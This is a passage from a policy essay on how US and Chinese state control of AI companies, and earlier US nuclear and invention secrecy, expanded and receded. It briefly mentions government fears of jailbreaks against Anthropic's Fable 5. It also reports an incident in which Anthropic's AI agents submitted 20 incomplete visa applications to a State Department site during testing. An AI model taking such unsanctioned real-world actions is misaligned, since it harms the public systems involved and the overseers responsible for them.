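The administration and Anthropic described the danger differently. The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and it considered the flaw narrow. Outsiders could not judge who was right without the technical evidence.

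According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, officials tried to persuade the company before compelling it, much as the Pentagon had done in February.

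Late in June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access worldwide. Bove judged that the market had returned to its state before the order. The measure lasted eighteen days, which is short for an emergency measure, so the case appears to support Posner and Vermeule's view that control eases as the danger passes.

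No second order of this kind has come to light, so officials' use of the power did recede. The Commerce Department could still send a similar letter to any AI company, but it already had that legal power before June 12, so the order didn't create it. The order also doesn't appear to have created a new agency or a lasting rise in spending.

Anthropic's practices changed more. The company promised to let federal authorities examine and test its frontier models before release, and to assign research teams to ensure its models met the government's security priorities. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. It hoped this would become the basis of industry-wide rules.

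Some of this would probably have happened without the order. Executive Order 14409 had already invited companies to give the government early access, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected users from the beginning. The continued limits on Mythos 5 are therefore weak evidence that emergency control outlasts the emergency, although the government now had a say in who received the model. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to end its dispute with the administration.

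The precedent is easier to trace to the order. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the June restrictions as an example of what the government could do to AI companies. Lawyers and executives also now know that one letter can take a leading American product off the market within hours.

Whether this counts as persistence depends on how the danger is defined. If the danger was one way of getting past Fable's safeguards, the formal control ended when officials were satisfied with the company's response. If the danger was that models can find and exploit software flaws, it continues, and Anthropic's promises are a response to it and have not outlasted it. The case therefore shows that a government can quickly withdraw a formal order on AI, but not yet that informal control outlasts its cause.

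The order may also have ended sooner because it cut off American businesses. It was written to restrict foreign nationals, who have little political influence in the United States, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. If it had been able to, fewer Americans would have had a reason to object.

### Requests that work like licences

OpenAI also held back a model, though it had not received an export-control order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, quotes OpenAI's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". RANE worried that the new restrictions would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light"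 for a broad launch.

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing measures or when companies would start following the framework. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). In October Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether companies that followed it could share their models with foreign governments.

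Conner also makes the fullest argument that the framework amounts to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. No single measure gave it this power. He argues that the June order made later requests hard to refuse because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. He adds that without published rules, the government could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

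The free-market James Madison Institute has a similar worry to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that strongly opposes Trump. The institute warns that if the executive branch can keep a company from earning revenue, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

"Licensing" may be too strong a word, because a company can still legally refuse to take part and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The delays were also short. Clearance took 12 days for GPT-5.6, and Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, both less than the 30 days the order allows for government access. OpenAI may have cooperated partly for its own reasons, such as its business with the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot tell how it would have acted if the Commerce Department had left Anthropic alone.

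I would say the system controls the timing of releases much as a licensing system would, but without a licence's legal protections.

A regulator that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, and the company can ask a court to review the decision. An unwritten request leaves a judge very little to review. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

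### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, rivalry with China became the administration's main argument against a general slowdown. On September 12, Amodei had called for companies to improve AI more slowly. Trump replied that China would benefit from American restrictions, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, called a slowdown unilateral disarmament, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that Michael opposed government ownership of AI companies and regulation before release, and preferred to enforce existing laws when a product caused harm.

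At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed an accord on safety principles at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. Michael is one of the force's three vice chairs, and the group has 120 days to send Trump recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that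 the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

The task force is considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. Such a requirement would bring back compulsory reporting less than two years after Trump ended it, although companies would report harm that had already happened instead of test results. Clayton's example, in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, was an accident in which AI agents made by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August.

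In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, Clayton also names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals and insists that the United States must stay ahead of them. As intelligence director, he oversees the assessment of foreign threats, and he will now also recommend how the government should control AI. Supporters of the ratchet theory worry about this combination of roles. But the force has members from outside the intelligence agencies, and its recommendations could limit officials as well as companies.

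Michael was blunter about the government's powers, promising in October to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. SBS's Korean-language account of the interview, *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, adds that he mentioned restrictions on technology that could help an adversary and on foreign nationals' use of software. He thought companies should improve their own protection against spies rather than have the government take it over.

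Michael's threat would change the purpose of the June measure. The Commerce Department had used export controls because of an alleged flaw in one product, whereas Michael described them as a general way to get cooperation. But his threat was only a remark in an interview, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues these orders.

Meanwhile the government's civilian testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was losing independence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press) cites two former officials who said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its safety research. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre's published tests had let outsiders check the claims of both companies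 and officials, and they lost that check while the White House was taking a larger part in decisions about releases. Some people thought, however, that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

### Fewer general rules and more case-by-case control

Since 2023 the government has loosened the published rules that apply to all AI companies and tightened its control over particular products, through case-by-case decisions by a few officials. In 2024 a company with a very powerful new model had to report to the government but could release the model when it liked. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI did not have to file such a report, but it waited for the administration's approval before a broad launch.

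Rivalry with China better explains why the US loosened its control of AI than why it tightened it. Officials mentioned the race mainly when they rejected regulation or a slowdown. When they restricted a company, they usually cited hackers, an unreliable supplier or AI agents that had caused trouble. Even rivalry's role in deregulation is uncertain, because Trump and much of the industry disliked Biden's rules for other reasons, and Trump might have ended them even without a Chinese competitor.

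Rivalry probably had more influence on the tools officials used. Congress wrote the modern export-control and supply-chain laws largely with foreign adversaries in mind. When Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, they had no law on dangerous AI models, but they had a power to keep technology from foreigners. They could use it within hours, and using it stopped an American company from serving Americans. A government without foreign rivals might have worried just as much about hacking but had fewer ways to act immediately.

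The administration's hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation, and Lin's finding of retaliation supports it for one of the Pentagon's designations. But that hostility cannot explain everything, because officials also asked OpenAI to delay a model.

AI companies still choose their own research, staff and prices, so the state does not command them, and Michael himself opposed government ownership. Soft nationalization describes the arrangement better, though the government has so far not regulated the companies in detail.

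A future president could stop asking companies to wait for approval without repealing any law. But the export-control and supply-chain powers would remain, as would the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of FASCSA, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturned it.

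## How rivalry has changed China's control of AI

Long before frontier AI existed, the Chinese state had more power over its technology companies than the American government had over its own, so rivalry with the United States did not create that power. In 2025 and 2026, however, Chinese officials extended several existing controls to private AI companies, affecting which foreign chips they buy, where their leading staff travel and who may own them.

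The evidence varies in quality. Beijing publishes its regulations and some of its decisions, but officials often give companies instructions in closed meetings, and foreign news agencies learn of those instructions from unnamed sources.

### State steering and the chip programme

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese arrangement "state steering". Companies must file or register their models with regulators. They face data rules, cybersecurity reviews and informal guidance, and the state buys AI services and influences who gets computing power. The agency that supervises the central government's own companies is pressing them to build more computing capacity. Beijing has little need to seize a laboratory because it already has so many ways to influence one.

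The Chinese government also has reasons not to tighten its control of AI laboratories. The best ones depend on commercial customers, contact with foreign researchers, and young engineers who could leave. A laboratory that answered mainly to officials might lose its staff and fall behind, even if the state gave it plenty of computers.

American writers often sum up the Chinese system as military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Cairo Review considers that too simple and finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But the Chinese military is secretive, so the lack of public evidence proves little. Entities linked to the military have tried to get advanced American chips through unofficial channels, according to a Reuters review of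 more than 100 tenders and academic papers described in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

The state directs chipmaking much more closely than AI models. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build almost every part of the semiconductor supply chain in China. The government supports the companies that build chipmaking machines, and Huawei, a private company, coordinates much of the work.

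This is also the clearest case of American pressure changing Chinese policy. In 2014 China set out to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. According to Chan, the effort accelerated after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker, and again after the American export controls of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent. Beijing would have wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the rivalry better explains how fast and broad the programme became than why it exists.

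### American chips that Beijing keeps out

In July 2025 the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Within weeks Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government and security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

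The same thing happened with the H200, which is almost six times as powerful. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its export, and ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about buying it. In January Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy the chip unless necessary and told customs agents to keep it out. An unnamed source in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* called this "basically a ban for now".

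By November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia's on-the-record statements are consistent with some obstruction. Its chief executive said after the H20 guidance that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. In November Nvidia confirmed, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

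Beijing tightened control of chip purchases just as Washington relaxed its own restrictions. Fear of dependence would explain this timing better than a simple response to American pressure. A ban on buying foreign chips matters only when someone is willing to sell them, and good American chips would take customers from Huawei. Analysts also suggested that Beijing was holding out for concessions before Trump's visit to China. If bargaining was the main reason, officials could drop the restriction after a deal, but if they want self-sufficiency, it should last until Chinese chips are good enough, whatever Washington does.

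Companies have not fully complied. Some chips reached China through intermediaries. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards.

### Travel limits on AI staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some of them needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). The restrictions covered people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whom officials chose for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business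 Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

The government has published a narrower rule, which took effect on September 15, 2026 (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans for other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Article 6 entitles the person to written reasons and information about how to appeal, unless telling them might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

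The regulation does not authorise the travel approvals that Bloomberg described. It applies only after a violation, and lawyers writing in Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) conclude that officials may not use it to keep people in China just because of their job or employer. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the approvals rest on some other authority or on informal instructions. Officials may still apply the regulation broadly. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that its terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

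### The Manus decision

The best-documented measure is Beijing's decision to undo an American takeover. In March 2025, a Chinese startup called Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Three months later, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on January 8, 2026. On April 27, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to reverse it.

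The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reason beyond "laws and regulations". ECNS, a state media outlet, gave more explanation in *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026). It objected to companies "shedding their Chinese identity" before selling themselves abroad, and argued that Chinese engineers had done the early research in China. By that reasoning, a company cannot avoid Chinese review by registering abroad.

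Meta and Manus complied with the order to reverse their deal. In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and that some might lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The case may also have led to wider restrictions. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports second-hand that American investment in ByteDance and the AI startups Moonshot and StepFun now needs government approval.

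### How much of this was new

| | Already in place | Change in 2025 and 2026 | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | State support for Chinese chipmakers | Officials discourage or block purchases that Washington allows | Unnamed sources, with partial support from Nvidia |
| Travel approval | Limits on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms | Limits on leading AI staff at private firms, and some relatives | Unnamed sources |
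| Exit bans | A general law on leaving and entering China | An explicit ground for breaches of technology controls | Published regulation |
| Foreign takeovers | Security review rules in force since 2021 | Probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign AI acquisition under those rules | Published decision |

In most of these cases, officials applied an existing kind of control to a new group of people or companies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the Manus decision as probably the first of its kind. If so, the legal power had existed for about five years before anyone saw it used this way. The American government also used existing laws against Anthropic, but the company could go to court, while a Chinese engineer stopped at the airport may not even learn why.

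Rivalry has therefore made Chinese AI development more hierarchical where chips, people and ownership cross the country's borders. There is much less evidence that rivalry has changed who decides what a laboratory researches or when it releases a model. Private companies still make most of those decisions, within the state's general rules.

### Whether Beijing is racing to build AGI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services, as national programmes from the 2017 AI development plan to the recent "AI Plus" initiative set out. By contrast, Americans who want the state to direct AI development and those who want companies left free both assume that China is racing to AGI. Spending gives Chan's view some support. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft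 spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, with detailed technical reports, so that anyone can download and adapt them. A government that regarded these models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to allow this, because a published model can't be recalled. Chinese officials encourage open-source work because it spreads Chinese technology, so open release doesn't show that the state leaves the companies alone. Officials appear to guard the people who know how to build new models more closely than they guard existing models.

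There are good reasons to doubt that this settles the question. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI themselves, and that Chinese laboratories are working on coding and on long tasks that AI agents perform alone, two of the abilities that would let AI speed up AI research. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials would allow companies a limited number of H200 chips for training models but wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. This might show that Beijing cares a great deal about frontier AI, or only that Chinese chips are good enough for running models.

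China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a choice. Chan names both constraints and government priorities as causes of the Chinese approach. If constraints matter more, the strategy could change as the chip supply grows, and Chinese chipmakers hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within two years. The case that the state is racing to AGI would become much stronger if it concentrated the new chips in one or two laboratories for very large training runs. Spreading them among factories, hospitals and cloud companies would support Chan's view.

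For now, the evidence favours Chan's account of what the government wants. The evidence about what the laboratories would do with more computing power is weaker.

### What each reading means for the American argument

If China is racing to AGI, the warnings about theft and about delay are both worth taking seriously, and the dispute between the two American camps is still unresolved.

If China mainly wants its AI to be widely used, the argument for an American Manhattan Project is much weaker, because a secret laboratory would do little to help American products compete with free Chinese ones. Chan instead favours more electricity for data centres, more American open models and more computing power for universities. This reading of China's aims fits the AI Action Plan's goal of getting the world to use American technology, but it also weakens the claim that the United States cannot spare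 a few months for safety testing. If customers choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and easy to adapt, a two-month delay in an American release will not necessarily affect their choice.

Unpredictable restrictions could do more harm. The Cairo Review argues that the June order against Anthropic gave foreign governments and companies a new reason to prefer open Chinese models, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers.

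The wide-use reading does not mean Beijing has promised restraint. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. A country that close behind could decide to pursue AGI after an American company had shown how to build it, so a long American pause would carry some risk under either reading.

### How an American bill became a Chinese security concern

Each government's precautions also give the other grounds for alarm. In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips, in order to limit China's access to advanced American chips, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有"后门"漏洞* (2025). On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden ways into a device, in the H20. Its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*,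 cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that, according to American experts, the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The guidance against buying the H20 followed within days or weeks.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may also have welcomed a reason to help Chinese chipmakers, since Washington had allowed the H20 back on the market that month. But a requirement like Cotton's would have put an American tracking feature in the chips, making the Chinese suspicion partly true.

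Chinese and American analysts both draw broad conclusions about the other government's control of AI companies. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a private company's principles limit national security. American analysts often take Beijing's steering of its AI laboratories as proof that it has already effectively nationalised them.

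## What ended and what stayed of wartime nuclear control after 1945

People who want a government AI project favour the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model, and their critics routinely cite it as a warning. The war that prompted it and the Cold War that followed are both over, so its controls have had time to end. Army command of the project ended sixteen months after Japan surrendered. The government kept its monopoly of nuclear materials until the 1960s and still has legal power over nuclear information.

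### How the Army ran the project

The first controls were voluntary. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States persuaded colleagues not to publish research on splitting uranium, because they feared Germany would use it. In 1942, the Army took direct command of the research and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The government owned the plants and hired companies such as DuPont to run them.

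Groves divided the work into compartments so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Most of the roughly 125,000 people on the project at its peak did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Scientists talked more freely inside the Los Alamos laboratory, but many still thought the secrecy went against scientific ideals (Harris 2021, *How nuclear information has been hidden*).

The project cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid most of the spending in general items of the military budget. Congress had little oversight of the project. In 1944 officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb, and those leaders got the money approved without explaining it to other members.

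The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the secrecy from these beginnings to the present in *Restricted Data* (2021). According to a scholarly RJISSF roundtable on the book, he treats the secrecy as a "regime", meaning "a bundle of thoughts, activities, and organizations". By that definition, it continues when the general in charge is replaced, because the habits and organisations remain.

### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

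War Department lawyers drafted a law for peacetime nuclear control in July 1945, before the war ended. It reached Congress in October as the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have put nuclear research under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers. Anyone who broke the commission's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Many of the project's scientists were appalled and, according to the American Physical Society, argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the weapons needed international control. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago got legal help from Edward Levi, a law professor. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked about breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation.

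President Truman withdrew his support for the bill. On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave control to civilians and encouraged scientists to share information. Groves thought it too weak on security, according to a history by Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Congress kept the civilian commission in McMahon's bill but rewrote the section on information, changing its title from "dissemination" to "control". It also added a committee of military officers to advise the commission. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, and the five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

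The scientists had won on military command but largely lost on secrecy. The act created a legal category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, and using that fuel for power, unless the commission released it. Other information becomes classified when an official decides that it is secret, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers therefore call it "born classified". The maximum penalties were also harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated, and included death, if a jury recommended it, for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States.

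Congress gained much more oversight than it had during the war. A joint committee of both houses had a legal right to full and current information about the commission's work, though it heard much of this in secret. The commission deferred to military opinion more than its civilian membership suggests. Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*, describes a furious 1948 letter from the scientist Louis Ridenour, a supporter of the McMahon bill, who thought the commission was afraid to displease the armed forces and the most conservative members of Congress.

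### Private industry and the *Progressive* case

The 1946 act made the government the only legal owner of the materials that can fuel a bomb and, with few exceptions, of the plants that produce them. In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies build and own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress legalised private ownership of the fuel in 1964, and the government did not sell its uranium enrichment business until 1998.

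Congress began to loosen the monopoly because it had found a commercial and diplomatic use for nuclear technology, even though the Cold War was getting more dangerous. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and a far more powerful thermonuclear device in August 1953. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that President Eisenhower wanted American industry to develop nuclear power and thought the government could share some materials and technology with friendly countries. The monopoly was also worth less by then, because the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb.

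The same law kept the legal category of restricted data, and in 1979 the government used it to ask a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design. The government argued that facts already in public could become secret again when someone combined them skilfully enough; it did not claim that Morland had stolen anything.

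Judge Robert Warren agreed to block publication after identifying ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. In September, someone else published similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether "born classified" is compatible with free speech.

Officials still wanted to keep the law even though it had failed to protect the secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report from an inquiry by the House Committee on Government Operations, prints a letter from the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's weapons work. The department wrote that "born classified" was as vital in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. Higgs's theory predicts such a change of reasons, but the new reasons had some basis, since India had tested a nuclear device in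 1974.

At the inquiry, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of prosecution had become a more useful weapon than the law itself. The department's lawyer said that might well be true but denied that it was deliberate policy.

### The four measures applied

The table applies the four measures of persistence to nuclear control ten years after the Second World War and since the end of the Cold War.

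| Measure | By 1955 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The Army has lost command; a civilian commission owns the fuel and licenses private reactors | Companies may own fuel and plants under licence; restricted data is still law |
| Use of the power | The commission is making thousands of weapons | The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but still maintains and classifies them |
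| Size | More than 2,400 warheads, compared with two at the end of 1945 | About 3,700 warheads in 2023, compared with about 22,000 in 1989 |
| Secrecy, precedents and habits | Secrecy rules cover private ideas as well as government ones | Officials released many records in the 1990s, then tightened their checks |

Only military command of research and production clearly ended soon after the war. The Army lost the laboratories and factories, but by the early 1960s the armed forces had custody of most of the finished weapons.

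Companies could not own a nuclear reactor until 1954 or its fuel until 1964. This history does not support Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing, which he uses to argue that companies would develop civilian AI once the initial danger had passed.

### An old power or a new enemy

Whether nuclear control outlasted its cause depends on what the cause was. If it was fear of a German bomb, control had outlasted it before the war ended. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he saw no reason to stay. Hardly anyone followed him, and the work went faster in 1945 than before. But the United States was still fighting Japan, so the wider emergency had not ended.

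After August 1945 that explanation no longer works. The War Department had already written its bill for permanent control while the Soviet Union was still an ally. This is good evidence for Higgs's claim that officials plan to keep emergency powers before they have a new enemy. The best reply is that the bomb itself had become the danger. Any industrial country might eventually build one, so even a government with no particular enemy in mind had reason to guard the materials.

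The Soviet threat better explains why the secrecy became so strict. McMahon had proposed encouraging the exchange of information, but Congress reversed this after the spy scandal. Soviet agents had in fact obtained detailed designs from Los Alamos. Without the Cold War, Congress would probably still have kept the materials under government control, but it might have passed an information section much closer to McMahon's draft. Soviet distrust also had much to do with the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control.

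Control of restricted data therefore outlasted the war that produced it, but for the next 45 years it also served to guard against a new rival, so that period can't show whether the control would have ended without one.

### What changed after the Soviet Union collapsed

The end of the Cold War is a better test, though an imperfect one because Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States closed several plants that had made plutonium and bomb parts. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed that the government had conducted 204 nuclear tests in secret, and her department released large numbers of old records.

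Congress partly reversed this openness in 1998, when it ordered officials to recheck records they had released or were about to release, in case any contained restricted data. Ordinary government secrets now normally become public after 25 years unless officials claim an exemption, but restricted data has no such deadline.

The three weapons laboratories survived as well. When testing stopped, they began using experiments and computer simulations to check that old warheads still worked. In 2024 Congress gave the weapons programme about $19 billion, even though the stockpile was about 83 percent smaller than in 1989. A supporter of the ratchet theory would say the laboratories had found another task, as the War Finance Corporation did after 1918. A defender of the laboratories would say that a country with any nuclear weapons needs people who understand them, and that much of the recent spending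 replaces worn-out plants and responds to Russia and China.

Soon after the Cold War ended, many scientists complained that the government had kept the classification system at peak levels, according to Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*. But new classification decisions, counting government secrets of all kinds, fell from about 500,000 a year at the end of the Cold War to 105,263 in 1996, according to StrategyPage (2008), a military news site. The number rose to 351,150 in 2004, after the September 11 attacks. If these figures are right, new secrecy receded when the danger did and grew again with the next one. But they count only new secrets, and people who complain about secrecy may be thinking of all the old ones.

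### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent records let researchers count new and old secrets separately. A secrecy order stops the Patent Office from granting a patent and forbids the inventor to describe the invention to anyone without permission. Congress first allowed such orders in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped that condition in 1940 and made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defense agency believes disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue the order. The system still works this way (Federal Register, 2025).

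An order lasts one year unless the agency renews it. Under the 1951 act, however, orders stayed in force without review during a national emergency, and Truman had declared one in December 1950 because of the Korean War. Congress ended that emergency through the National Emergencies Act, but the last orders covered by the emergency did not need renewing until March 1979, more than 25 years after the fighting in Korea stopped. The House Committee on Government Operations compared the system to "an automated lighthouse" because it ran with so little attention.

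| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | 727 |
| December 1944 | 8,293 |
| Summer 1951 | 3,435 |
| December 1958 | 6,149 |
| March 1979 | about 3,300 |
| 1991 | 6,193 |
| 2005 | 4,915 |
| 2014 | 5,520 |
| 2024 | 6,471 |

The figures up to 1979 come from the House committee, and the 1991 figure comes from Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents*. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) obtained or compiled the later figures from Patent Office data. They appear in his articles *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy* (2006) and *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (2014), and in the table *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

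After the Second World War, defense agencies had to reassess the orders, and officials lifted most of them. The number fell again in 1979, when agencies had to justify each order for the first time in decades. It had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the previous 20 years, so the agencies apparently gave up at least a fifth of the orders. After the Cold War, the total fell by about 21 percent between 1991 and 2005. It then rose past its 1991 level but has not returned to its 1979 level.

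This looks like a ratchet, but the total combines orders left over from old dangers with orders that respond to new ones. The two can be separated for the ten fiscal years from 2015 to 2024, using the 2024 table and an earlier edition from FAS. In that time agencies imposed 1,195 new orders and lifted 244:

5,520 + 1,195 − 244 = 6,471

Agencies lifted about 24 secrecy orders a year, or 0.4 percent of the total. At 24 a year, it would take more than 130 years to lift half of them, even if agencies imposed no new ones. Some of the oldest date from the early 1940s, and Wellerstein believes these almost certainly concern nuclear technology, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. In 1977, Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a way to keep radar working despite enemy jamming. He received it in 2014.

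New secrecy orders have become rarer relative to the number of patent applications. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, or 2.3 per thousand applications. It now receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Even the 356 orders issued in 2024, an unusually high number, come to only 0.6 per thousand. Agencies have therefore become less likely to make an invention secret, but they rarely lift existing orders. Whether emergency control appears to recede or persist depends on whether one counts new orders or old ones.

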